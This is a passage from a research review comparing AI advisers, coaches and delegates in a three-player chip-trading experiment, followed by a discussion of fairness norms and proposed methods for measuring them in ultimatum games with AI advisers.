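*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared advisers with delegates directly. Its 243 participants played trading games in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours and privately knew what each colour was worth to them. Players took turns to propose a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. The game ended after nine turns, and players earned more if they had increased the total value of their chips.

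Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adviser recommended an offer or a response and gave reasons. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate chose and made the move for the player. All three players in a game had access to the same kind of help, and each could decide on every turn whether to use it.

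The researchers measured what share of the largest possible gain each group achieved. They took their human baseline from an earlier experiment in which 72 people played without AI and achieved 53.7%.

| Help available | Change from the human baseline, in percentage points | p-value, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 | 1.00 |
| Coach | +2.6 | 1.00 |
| Delegate | +8.4 | .10 |

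The adviser produced no measurable gain. The delegate's advantage was significant on its own (p = .03) but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help. It may also be an overestimate, because groups with a delegate did slightly better than the 59.5% the model achieved in simulations where it played for everyone, even though they made about half of their offers themselves. Participants were also not randomised between these groups and the baseline, which came from an earlier experiment with the same recruitment criteria, pay and game interface.

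Participants used the adviser for 54.9% of their offers and sent its recommendation unchanged in 70.6% of those cases, so roughly 39% of all offers in these games were exactly what the adviser had recommended. The delegate made 48.5% of offers, all of them unedited.

According to Zhu and colleagues, the delegate helped by proposing large, asymmetric trades that benefited both sides. In the other games, people filtered out many of these trades by editing or ignoring the model's suggestions. But people sent most of the adviser's recommendations unchanged, so this filtering can explain the missing gain only if they were especially likely to edit or ignore the most valuable ones.

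A fairness norm might explain why people would do this. The earlier experiment attributed the poor results of human groups partly to cautious trading and partly to a habit of swapping chips one for one, which it described as a fairness norm. One-for-one swaps look fair, but they can divide the gains very unequally.

Suppose red chips are worth 10 cents to Ana and 20 cents to Ben, and green chips are worth 50 cents to Ana and 20 cents to Ben. If Ana gives Ben three red chips for three green ones, she gains $1.20 and he gains nothing. If she gives him seven red chips for three green ones, they each gain 80 cents. But neither player knows what the chips are worth to the other, so the only equality they can both see is in the number of chips traded.

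If people in the adviser games followed the same norm, the adviser's explanations did not displace it. But they may instead have avoided asymmetric trades because they expected the other players to decline, found the trades confusing or distrusted the model, whose strength the instructions did not mention. Zhu and colleagues also did not test an adviser that gave no explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations weakened or strengthened the norm.

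Giving everyone the same adviser did not create an obvious new standard either. Conditions for one were poor because each player saw recommendations privately and had only three turns to propose a trade. Players also preferred to keep control. When the researchers asked which help they would want in another game, 44% chose the adviser and 19% chose the delegate.

### How to measure the norm itself

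All these studies infer norms from behaviour, and the same behaviour can have several causes. A responder may demand more because she thinks fairness requires it, because she is angry or because she expects a better offer. Erlei and colleagues asked responders whether the adviser was unfair, but this measures personal opinion. Under Bicchieri's definition of a norm, researchers also need to know what people think others do and approve of.

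Krupka and Weber (2013) developed a way to measure the second of these expectations in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*. Participants read about a situation and rate how socially appropriate each possible action is, from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate". They earn money if their rating matches the one other participants chose most often. Someone who sees nothing wrong with offering 20 cents, but thinks most people would disapprove, therefore earns more by rating the offer as inappropriate.

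To study advisers, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups and describe a different version of the ultimatum game to each. In the first version, nobody has an adviser. In the second, only the proposer has one. The third is the same as the second, except that both players read an explanation of the adviser. In the fourth, both players have the same explained adviser. Each group would rate every offer from 0 to 50 cents on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose an offer of 40 cents averages 0.4 when nobody has an adviser but 0.1 when the proposer has one. That would be direct evidence that the adviser had changed the norm, even if nobody's offers changed.

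The comparisons could also help separate the four ways an adviser might matter. If low offers lost approval when only the proposer had the explained adviser but regained it when both sides did, the unequal advantage would be the likely cause. If they lost as much approval in both cases, people might be objecting to the calculation or to the proposer's lack of an excuse for a low offer. Some groups could be told that the adviser recommends 45 cents. If approval of that offer were then higher than when the adviser gave no figure, people would probably be treating the recommendation as a standard.

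The payment rewards people for matching others, so they may choose an obvious answer even if it isn't a norm. An even split might get a high rating in every version just because people expect others to rate it highly, so changes in how they rate offers of 30 or 40 cents would be more informative. The ratings also don't measure what people expect others to do. To measure that, researchers could ask participants to predict the offers that real proposers make in each version and pay them for accuracy.
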